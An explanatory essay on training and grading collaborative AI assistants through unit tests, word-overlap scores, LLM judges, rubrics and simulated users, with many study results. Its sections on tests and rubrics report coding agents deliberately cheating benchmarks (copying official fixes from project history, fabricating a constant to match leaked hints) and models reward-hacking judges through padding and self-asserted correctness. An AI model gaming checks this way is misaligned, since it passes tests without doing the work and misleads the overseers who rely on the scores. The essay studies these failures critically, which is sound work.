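Wu and colleagues made two of their training tasks from existing collections of problems. BigCodeBench-Chat uses 600 programming problems and scores the code at the end of the conversation by its pass rate. MATH-Chat uses 200 problems from the hardest level of the MATH collection, and an LLM judge scores the final answer. The assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, and four versions that Wu and colleagues trained with their look-ahead reward.

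| Assistant | BigCodeBench-Chat pass rate | MATH-Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Imitating the highest-scoring replies | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| DPO on prepared conversations | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| PPO, another reinforcement learning method | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| DPO on new conversations during training | 13.0% | 16.5% |

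Wu and colleagues report improvements of 18.2% and 32.0%, which are relative gains of the last row over the prompted model. In absolute terms, the pass rate rose by 2 percentage points and the accuracy by 4, and the best assistant still got five out of six maths problems wrong. The 4-point gain is eight more correct answers out of 200, so some of it could be luck.

Newer models do far better at the maths, but not necessarily at the code. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 91.7% of the hard maths problems, but only 6.7% of its code passed the BigCodeBench tests. Managing the conversation's context differently raised the pass rate to 21.7%. In a separate experiment with GPT-5-mini, an LLM judge accepted 67.5% of the code. The models and runs differ and the samples are small, so the gap doesn't measure how lenient the judge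 was. The two checks also use different standards, since the judge compared the code with what the user had expressed in the conversation, while tests can also depend on details the user never mentioned.

### Matching a final answer

Answer matching finds the assistant's final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. Mistakes can happen before the comparison starts. A program that looks for identical text will reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". If the assistant solves a problem correctly but miscopies the result in a closing summary, a check that reads only the last answer will mark it wrong. An LLM judge is better at recognizing different ways of writing the same number, but it can also make mistakes.

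Code can also fail a check because of its format. In ColBench, the assistant has to submit its answer by writing "I WANT TO ANSWER:" followed only by Python. A correct function given earlier in the conversation without that phrase doesn't count as a submission, and a friendly sentence after the code could stop the program from running. Training on such a check partly teaches the assistant to follow the format. That is harmless, but some of an early rise in scores may come from better formatting rather than better help.

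Even perfect answer matching doesn't show who found the answer or whether the reasoning was sound. Suppose the correct answer is 42. One user pastes in the problem and the assistant solves it. Another works through it alone, makes a sign error, and gets to 42 after the assistant points to the faulty line. A third arrives with 42 already worked out and the assistant agrees. All three conversations score 1, and so does one in which the assistant reaches 42 through two mistakes that cancel out. The simulated user in MATH-Chat is GPT-4o-mini, a language model that can do some maths, so it may have contributed to some of the assistant's successes.

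For someone who only needs the number, it doesn't matter where it came from. For a student it matters a great deal.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of shared software have to look after code after it passes its tests, so their decisions are a useful comparison with test results. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks with automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

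The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged into the main codebase, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

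Maintainers rejected some changes over style or project conventions. They rejected others because the change broke other code or failed to fix the issue, which the tests had missed. The models were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, but it helped them that METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may do better.

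*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) found a much smaller gap. On one of its benchmarks, 50 of the 2,423 attempts that passed the tests failed a quality rubric, or about 2%. On another, 13 of 103 did, or about 13%. These results don't necessarily conflict with METR's, since meeting a rubric's minimum score may be easier than getting a maintainer's approval, and newer models may write cleaner code.

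Maintainers' approval is an imperfect measure of quality too. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looked at AI-written changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. Projects merged 73.5% of them, including many that triggered new warnings from an automated style checker.

Reviewers may also want an explanation of a change, which test results don't contain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed all automated checks. For changes that reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. Some of that difference may be prejudice against AI, but a reviewer who has to answer for the code later has good reason to want an explanation, and a reward based on tests gives the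 assistant no credit for providing one.

### Passing without doing the task

Some tests pass whether or not anyone has done the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 pieces of test code from coding agents and found that 80.2% had weak explicit checks or none. A test without an explicit check can still catch a crash, but it will pass even if the answer is wrong. Weak tests are a problem for trainers who use models to write them, and checking that the reference solution passes, as Zhou and colleagues did, won't reveal the weakness.

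Models can also cheat on purpose. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to check 3,810 passing attempts by coding agents for deliberate shortcuts that affected the grade. They counted a task as exploited if any passing attempt at it involved such a shortcut. On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software engineering tasks, the share of passed tasks that were exploited rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. The most common shortcut was to find the official fix in the project's saved history and copy it.

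The rates then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks, but that explains little of the drop, because Fable 5 had exploited 67% of the tasks that both models passed. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because the newer models may have had less access to the saved history or the internet. Rates also weren't high on every test. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Luo and colleagues report rates from 0% to 13%.

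An assistant in ColBench has no project history to search, but its simulated user can read the reference code. The obvious way to cheat would be to ask for that code, which is presumably one reason the user isn't allowed to write code. Smaller hints can also help an assistant cheat. In one Terminal-Bench attempt, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent made up a constant that happened to produce a result beginning with those characters.

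Hiding the scoring procedure probably reduces cheating. Luo and colleagues cite an audit in which OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. They suggest that access to the scoring code may partly explain the difference.

### Better tests

The strongest argument for tests is that people can find and fix faults in them. If a test accepts a bad function, a programmer can run it again, find the missing case and add it. A user's four-star rating is much harder to repair. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes such repairs to Terminal-Bench, which raised the pass rate on one task from 5% to 80%. On another, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old check had lost its comparison data and was accepting wrong outputs.

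Adding tests also catches more bad code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of leading models fell by 15 to 19 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Opus dropped from 74.4% to 58.0%, so more than a fifth of its passing solutions should have failed. It still ranked first, and the order of the other models changed little, so weak tests can be good enough for comparing models. They do more harm in training, where every bad solution that passes makes similar solutions more likely.

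Tests can also be too strict, so adding more isn't always better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Such tests reward a collaborative assistant for asking about details that the user doesn't care about. If the user can't answer, the assistant has to guess what the tests require.

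Graders can also check some of what ordinary tests leave out. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. This comes much closer to what a maintainer wants, but each task takes more than 40 hours of work, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. At that rate, a training set the size of ColBench's would take over 400,000 hours to write. A person or a model must also apply the rubric, since a computer can't simply run it like a test.

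## Can documents and designs be graded reliably enough to train on?

Essays and web pages rarely come with pass-or-fail tests, so trainers either measure how closely the finished work resembles a reference artifact or have an LLM judge grade it. Both methods' scores match people's judgments often enough to distinguish much better work from much worse. Using the scores for training is harder, because training reinforces whatever raises them, and longer or more confident writing can do that without improving the work.

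### Sharing words with an article

MediumDocEdit-Chat, the document task by Wu and colleagues, uses 100 articles from the blogging site Medium as reference artifacts. The simulated user is given one of the articles, asks for a document in vague terms, and comments on the drafts. A program then compares the final document with the article using BLEU, a measure of word overlap developed for machine translation.

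BLEU measures how many of the document's words also appear in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ w_n log p_n)

Here p_n is the share of the document's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. With equal weights w_n, the exponential is the geometric mean of the four shares. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the document is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the reference's length and c is the document's.

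Suppose the reference is "The library will close at noon on Friday for staff training", and two assistants write these notices:

- "The library will close at nine on Friday for staff training."
- "Staff have training on Friday, so the library shuts at 12."

The first notice gives the wrong time, but it shares ten of its eleven words and many longer runs of words with the reference, so it scores 0.70. The second notice is correct, but it shares only seven words and two pairs of words with the reference, and no run of three, so it scores 0. A full-length article usually shares a few longer runs with the reference, so zeros are rare, but a good article still loses points for using different words.

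On MediumDocEdit-Chat, the original model had a BLEU score of 32.2 out of 100. A prompt that encourages questions raised this to 35.0, and the four trained versions scored between 35.2 and 38.5. These scores don't show where the gains came from. BLEU penalizes short documents, and one half as long as the reference article keeps only 37% of its score, so asking how long the piece should be could raise BLEU a lot. Asking which objections the piece should answer might improve it more but raise BLEU less.

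Wu and colleagues had 201 participants each write a document with the original, the prompted or the trained assistant. Of those who used the trained assistant, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. But the training reward also included a length penalty and a judge's rating of interactivity, so we can't attribute the improvement to BLEU alone.

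BLEU works better on average than the library example suggests. Chang and colleagues took 889 requests that real users had sent to two chatbots and checked which reply each user preferred. Users preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score, measured against five AI-written references, 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer reply matched 65.1% of their choices, and two learned reward models did only slightly better than BLEU. The references had to be good, though. With a single reference from a very weak model, BLEU's agreement with users fell to 60.9%, worse than picking by length.

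Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a training reward. Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as one trained with a reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. So word overlap can be a useful reward when most good replies would use similar words. Good versions of a personal essay are less likely to do so, and MediumDocEdit-Chat has only one reference per task. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that overlap measures also miss a story's coherence and originality.

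### Looking like a web page

ColBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, has a design task as well as the programming task from the previous section. The assistant writes a web page in about 100 lines of HTML, and a browser displays it. A model that can process images plays the user, comparing each draft with a reference page and describing the differences.

The reward depends on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar pictures tend to get similar lists. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the final page, a, and that of the reference page, b:

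similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This equals 1 when the two lists are proportional to each other and falls as they diverge.

| Model | Similarity × 100 | "Win rate" against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no conversation | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 72.4 | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL | 77.7 | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 50.0% |

The win rate is also based on CLIP similarity, not human preferences. A model wins a task if its page is even slightly more similar to the reference than GPT-4o's page. The last two rows therefore show that the trained model and GPT-4o reproduce the reference about equally well, but not which pages people would prefer.

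Similarity is a fair score if the user really wants the reference page, and Zhou and colleagues define the task that way. They acknowledge that a real user might have only a general idea of the page. Such a user might be equally happy with a bakery site that has the menu on the left or the right, but only one matches the reference. CLIP also compares images of the pages, so a page with a broken "Order" button scores the same as one with a working button.

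### How a judge arrives at a grade

An LLM judge can accept a good document that shares few words with any reference document. The simplest method is to ask the judge for one overall grade. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, two models separately read the whole conversation and a summary of what the user wanted. Each writes a short explanation and gives a score from 0 to 10, based on how well the assistant met the user's intent and how useful and clear it was. The reward is the average of the two scores.

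Another method is to use a rubric with separate criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the grade like this:

R = [Σ w g over positive criteria + Σ |w| (1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w|

The judge sets g to 1 if a criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Negative weights are for things the work should avoid. For example, the rubric for the library notice might give +6 for the correct day and time, +2 for the reason and −2 for irrelevant details.

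| Notice | BLEU | Rubric grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's wording, wrong time | 0.70 | (0 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.4 |
| New wording, right time | 0 | (6 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 1 |

The rubric ranks the notices correctly only if the judge knows the library closes at noon. A judge who didn't know this would find both notices clear and complete, and could give both full marks. An assistant would then earn nothing by asking for the closing time, so the judge has to know the hidden goal.

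The judges in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* receive a goal that the assistant can't see. But the language model Qwen3-32B wrote these goals by summarising real conversations, and it is also one of the two judges. If it misidentified what a user wanted, its grades may repeat the mistake.

Imai and colleagues give their judge only the user's original request and the finished work. If a traveller mentions halfway through the conversation that museums bore them, the judge doesn't see this and may give top marks to a plan full of museums. The judge also can't look anything up. A travel plan needs flight numbers and named hotels and restaurants to earn 5 out of 5, but the judge can only assess whether these look real.

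### Do judges agree with people?

Two researchers on Imai and colleagues' team tested the judge by grading some of the same work with the same rubrics. They graded 60 travel plans, data analyses and literature reviews, and 42 data visualisations. They compared the grades using rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders put the work in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The judge's correlation with the human grades was .68 for the first group and .74 for the visualisations. The two humans' correlation with each other was .81, so the judge agreed with them somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

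These figures show that the judge applies a rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric captures what users want. In 155 sessions, the correlation between the judge's grade and the user's rating of the outcome was only .14. This may be partly because the judge didn't know the preferences that came up during the conversation. Users can also misjudge their results, for example by missing an error in an analysis. Still, a reward based on this judge would train the assistant towards something only loosely related to what users thought of the result.

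Agreement also depends on how researchers measure it. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts accepted 90.3% of the grades that LLM judges had given to 100 writing tasks. But the experts read the judge's score and reasoning before deciding. It is easier to accept a plausible grade than to arrive at the same one independently, so this figure is probably too high.

### What happens when an assistant trains on the grades

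*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the grades matters least because it averages out over thousands of conversations. A constant bias, such as an extra point for every draft, is also harmless because it leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. For this reason, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a rubric in its story-writing experiments to help a weak judge agree with an expert evaluator about advantages, even if their absolute scores differ.

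The harmful biases are towards things the assistant can control, such as length, flattery or claims about its own quality. Suppose eight drafts are equally good but the judge slightly prefers longer ones. The longest drafts then get positive advantages, on this task and the next. High agreement before training doesn't rule this out, because training can lead the assistant to write drafts unlike any that the researchers checked.

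Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with a small model trained to give single answers to medical and science questions, not to hold conversations. One judge provided the reward, while a panel of three stronger models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, the weaker of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. During training, among the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met by each version of the model, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge's most common mistake was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

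When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the panel of three models rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits, and that share didn't rise. But the answers got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

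The rubrics help to explain this. Over 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain. It is easy to list facts an answer should mention, but hard to list every way it could mislead or bore the reader. The model learned to include more, and its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The panel consists of AI models, so these results don't show how much people would have minded.

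*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares judged scores with human preferences. Training raised an assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the simulated user it had trained with. People then wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements with the trained and untrained assistants side by side. They preferred the trained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

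The simulated user was also a problem. People preferred a second assistant, trained with the same judges and rubric but a more realistic simulated user, to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. They also preferred it to the first trained assistant 57.3% of the time, even though the judges gave the two nearly equal scores (88.5 and 88.7) when both talked to the first simulated user.

### Different judges and stricter questions

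If the judge that provides the reward also does the final evaluation, a model can appear to improve by learning to satisfy that judge's biases. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that, in medical consultations, training on a rubric raised coverage of expected content by 5 points but lowered appropriateness, which wasn't part of the reward, by 28. When two outside judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. A judge from the same model family as the training judge found a smaller loss.

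Training also increased the disagreement between judges. Before training, on about a quarter of the criteria written by physicians, a judge from the training judge's family accepted the answer but an outside judge rejected it. After training, this happened on nearly half.

Trainers can therefore use a separate judge to decide when to stop. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family grades the assistant every 20 training steps, and a growing gap between its scores and the training judge's is a warning sign. The training judge's scores alone don't give this warning. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that judge's scores were still rising at or near the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost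 a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but Mahmoud and colleagues found almost the same mix of mistakes in both. Averaging such judges would reduce noise but leave much of their shared bias.

Asking the judge for evidence can keep it from rewarding an assistant's unsupported claims about its own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to state that their answers were correct, and the judge could reward them for it. The researchers flagged 3,082 such responses, which averaged 0.83 out of 1. The scores fell when the judge had to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. Requiring quotes stops an assistant from earning credit for missing content, but it doesn't stop the assistant from adding content that nobody needs.

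Better rubrics can discourage padding. For its story-writing model, *POLARIS* (2026) compared AI-written stories with human ones and added three criteria for common faults in the AI stories, including predictability and cliché. Other methods make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the assistant can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

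Checklists written for individual conversations also seem to help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested its two trained assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of real conversations with about 11 checklist items each. Three judges that hadn't been used in training decided by majority vote whether a reply satisfied each item. The assistant that people had found no better than the original beat it 55.4% of the time, and the one that people preferred beat it 68.4% of the time. The checklists exaggerated both gains but ranked the assistants in the same order as people did. The tasks were different too, so the checklists and new judges may not fully explain this result.

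### Is a graded document a verified success?

Chang and colleagues treat BLEU as a "verifiable reward", and Zhou and colleagues call their measures objective. These terms are accurate in the sense that anyone can rerun the program and get the same number. But the scores measure only whether a text shares words with a reference or a page looks like a reference page, which is why the library notice could get a BLEU score of 0.70 despite being incorrect.

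A judge's grade is less certain, because it predicts what a careful reader would think. How much of the grade is verified depends on what the judge can check. For data analyses, Imai and colleagues give the judge excerpts from the code that ran and its results, so it can check the report's numbers against them. For travel plans, the judge sees only the request and the plan. A trainer could add a program that looks up the flights and adds up the prices, making those parts of the grade about as reliable as a unit test, but the judge would still have to guess whether the trip suits the traveller.

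## Does success with a simulated user carry over to people?

In training, a language model nearly always plays the user in the conversations that produce the work to be scored, mostly because of cost. One training run in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used about 100,000 conversations. When Wu and colleagues tested their assistants on people, they paid $10 per conversation, and conversations lasted 28.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 100,000 conversations with people would cost $1 million and take about 47,000 hours. With simulated users, the run took about three days on eight graphics processors.

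People are also hard to reuse. GRPO compares several conversations about the same task, and a simulated user starts each one afresh, but a person who has already seen one draft starts the next with a better idea of what to ask for.

### The instructions behind a simulated user

A simulated user is usually an ordinary assistant model instructed to play a person. For the document task, Wu and colleagues give this model the whole article that the user is supposed to want and instruct it not to copy from it. They also instruct it to make vague requests at first, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. Before each message, the simulated user summarises the assistant's current draft and considers how the draft falls short of the article. It ends the chat when it is satisfied or decides that the assistant can't help.

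These instructions help explain why asking questions works well in training. The simulated user holds back details on purpose, can use the article to answer almost any question, and never gets tired of reading. A real person may get tired of reading, may not know the answer, or may give up after the third question.

A simulated user also loses nothing when the assistant does everything. It won't have to maintain the function next year or defend the essay in a seminar, and a complete draft fits its instructions to minimise effort. Some researchers train AI tutors with simulated students, which also lose nothing when the tutor does the work because they never have to take an exam.

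### Easier than real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. An AI agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or orders, and a program checks whether the final database matches the expected one. The researchers had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

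The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than the people. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they usually changed course quietly instead of objecting. The researchers scored each habit with the formula

similarity = 100 × 2 min(m, h) / (m + h)

where m is how often the simulator does something and h is how often people do. If people objected in 15% of conversations and a simulator in 5%, the simulator would score 50. An overall index combines these scores with how closely the simulator matches people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. A more capable model wasn't necessarily a more realistic user, as GPT-5 scored 72.4 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini 72.1.

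Cooperative simulated users make an agent look more successful than it is with real people. In *MIMESIS*, an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when one of three leading models played the user.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a more mixed pattern with an older agent, GPT-4o. They chose 18 shop tasks on which its success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With people in the United States it averaged 45.2%, but the differences were larger on some groups of tasks. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of that second difference may be chance, since five failed attempts don't prove that a task is impossible.

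An average success rate can also hide which people the agent serves badly. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. If the simulated users in training all write like speakers of Standard American English, the assistant isn't rewarded for getting better at helping speakers of African American Vernacular English.

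Participants in both studies were role-playing from instructions about what to buy or return. The results therefore reflect how people communicate, but not how they behave when their own money is at stake.

### Same training, different simulated user

An unrealistic simulated user could still be good enough for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, several times and changing only the simulated user.

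One simulated user was a role-playing model with instructions adapted from Wu and colleagues. The other was the same model, fine-tuned on the user's side of about 270,000 real ChatGPT conversations to predict what the person would write next and when they would leave. Its messages can be ambiguous and often leave out information.

The table shows the judges' scores, out of 100, with the role-playing user and with another fine-tuned simulator that was not used to train either assistant. The last column shows how often people preferred each trained assistant to the untrained one, with 95% confidence intervals.

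| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with unfamiliar simulator | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |

Training with the role-playing user added 20 points when the assistant talked to that same user, but only 12 with the unfamiliar one. The two trained assistants did about equally well with the role-playing user, so testing with that user alone would not have shown a difference between them.

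The 283 participants chose their writing topics from a list. For at least five turns, each person picked the better of two assistants' replies and continued the conversation from that reply. They often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as personal and attentive to context, though some found its replies too long. The other trained assistant seemed thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

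These people chose between replies, not finished documents. Both assistants had to continue from whichever reply the person chose, so neither could follow its own plan over several turns. The study is therefore good evidence about which replies people prefer, but weaker evidence about which assistant would help them produce a better document.

The researchers also tried making the role-playing user more realistic, and tested the trained assistant on WildBench, the checklist benchmark. Starting each conversation with a real person's first message raised its win rate against the untrained assistant from 55.4% to 59.9%. Adding personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist, raised it to 61.3%, still below the 68.4% achieved with the fine-tuned user. Basing the role-playing user on a larger model did not help significantly, but a larger fine-tuned user raised the win rate to 75.0%.

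The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulated user, and it did well. It learned to write single replies to real, recorded conversations, using the same judges. It beat the untrained assistant 67.9% of the time and the one trained with the basic role-playing user 63.0% of the time. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations, but training with a poor simulated user may still be worse than training without one.

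### The 201 paid writers

Wu and colleagues also trained with a simulated user, but people liked the resulting assistant. They recruited 201 writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who rated the interaction every three turns, then rated the document and the whole experience at the end.

Wu and colleagues report that training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. The satisfaction figure appears to be in percentage points, since it matches the gap between the trained and original assistants in the share of documents rated "very good". People also spent 15.6% less time with the trained assistant than with the version prompted to ask questions. One writer criticised the prompted version for asking the same questions "over and over". Ratings of the original assistant fell in later turns, while ratings of the other two rose. Some writers praised the trained assistant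 for raising things they hadn't thought of, but one complained that it asked for information they had already given.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. Wu and colleagues used a larger model and a different reward, which accounted for later turns and included task success, length and interactivity. Their participants each worked with one assistant throughout, so there was time for a good question to improve the result.

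The participants' instructions may also have helped. Wu and colleagues required at least eight exchanges, asked people to answer the assistant's questions thoughtfully, and told them not to paste in all their notes at once. In effect, they asked people to behave like the simulated user. Without these instructions, people might ignore the questions or leave after two turns. The eight-exchange minimum also limited how much time an assistant could save by writing a good draft immediately.

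The writers scored the quality of their own documents and received $10 regardless of quality. The study didn't measure how well they understood their documents, such as whether they could explain the argument or revise it without the assistant. A writer who had contributed very little could still give the document a score of 10 and finish early, and both would count in the assistant's favour.

### Do the results apply to unit tests?

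In the experiment with two simulated users, the reward was a judge's score of the whole conversation, so the results apply only partly to rewards based on tests. A cooperative user can make the conversation look better to a judge. A unit test runs only the code, so a cooperative user can affect the score only indirectly, by supplying information the assistant needs to pass. On τ-bench, which checks success automatically, the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate was still about 20 points higher with simulated users than with people.

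On WildBench, the choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the basic role-playing user by 12.9 percentage points in the share of checklist items satisfied. The gap was 10.2 points for editing and not significant for maths or coding. The researchers suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend mainly on problem-solving ability, which this training barely changed.

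The simulated user may still matter when trainers reward code that passes tests. WildBench provides the conversation up to the last reply, so the assistant doesn't have to find anything out. In ColBench, the assistant has to ask for the missing details, and the simulated user can read the reference code. An assistant trained there could learn to ask precise technical questions that many real users couldn't answer. To test this, researchers could train two assistants on the same tests with different simulated users, then have people program with both.

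### Simulators that learn from people

Fine-tuned simulated users also cause problems for tests because they tend to wander off the task. If one leaves without mentioning hyphens, the word-count function may fail its tests through no fault of the assistant. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured how often simulators do both. They counted a conversation as valid if the user conveyed at least 80% of the task's requirements, ended the chat properly, avoided basic faults such as repeating itself, and passed as human in at least one of three programs that try to detect simulated users.

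The fine-tuned user that had produced the 58.1% result did this in only 14.1% of conversations. Gul and colleagues' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, did it in 46.2%. They trained it with rewards for staying on task and for fooling a detector, which they retrained every 25 steps. When the detector was fixed, the simulator quickly learned to fool it by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations.

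*MIMESIS* comes closest to showing what a realistic simulated user adds when the reward is task success. The researchers trained their simulator on real conversations and on people's explanations of why they wrote their messages. They also trained it in 13 difficult behaviours, such as hiding a criterion, gradually changing the requirements and refusing to clarify. They then used GRPO with the same task rewards to train two assistants, one with this simulator as the user and the other with GPT-5.5.

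Across eight sets of tasks and nine unfamiliar simulated users, the first assistant averaged 29.54 and the second 26.10. The first scored higher with all nine users, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. Its lead was 4.25 points when GPT-5.6 played the user, although GPT-5.6 is closely related to the model used to train the second assistant. This is good evidence that practice with difficult users carries over to other simulated users, but it doesn't show how much carries over to people.

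A simulated user can also provide the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that writes a private "latent evaluation state" before each message, including a thought about the assistant's last reply and a rating from 1 to 5. To create training examples, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer these evaluations from real conversations. They trained a small assistant to raise its average rating over the conversation, which replaces the terminal reward with a score for every turn.

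| Simulated user | Source of reward | WildBench checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | User's own ratings | 40.5% |
| With private evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| With private evaluations | User's own ratings | 41.4% |

With the same source of reward, the new simulator added only about one point to a gain of more than ten, and results varied by up to a point between test runs. The clearer benefit was that training with the simulator's own ratings took less than half as much computing as training with a separate judge.

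Naous and colleagues also compared simulators' ratings with people's ratings of 909 conversations about maths and documents. The simulator used in training matched people's ratings better than a role-playing model of the same size did, with a correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.24, but the match was still loose. The simulator's ratings also predict user satisfaction rather than the success of the work, so an assistant could learn to raise them by pleasing the user, as Meta's chatbot did when it was trained on predicted hearts from users.

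## Whose goal is checked when the goal takes shape during the work?

A simulated user in training usually has a complete goal before sending the first message. The check uses the same goal, and nothing in the conversation can change it, so the assistant only has to uncover and meet it.

Designers accept the assumption that users start with a fixed goal because it makes scoring reliable. Zhou and colleagues defend ColBench's use of a clear reference for this reason, even though real users may have only a general idea of what they want. The assumption is reasonable for many tasks. For example, someone who needs a function that applies a known tax rule has a fixed goal, even if they describe it badly. The assumption fits essays, designs and plans less well, because people often work out what they want by reacting to drafts.

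### A summary that becomes a table

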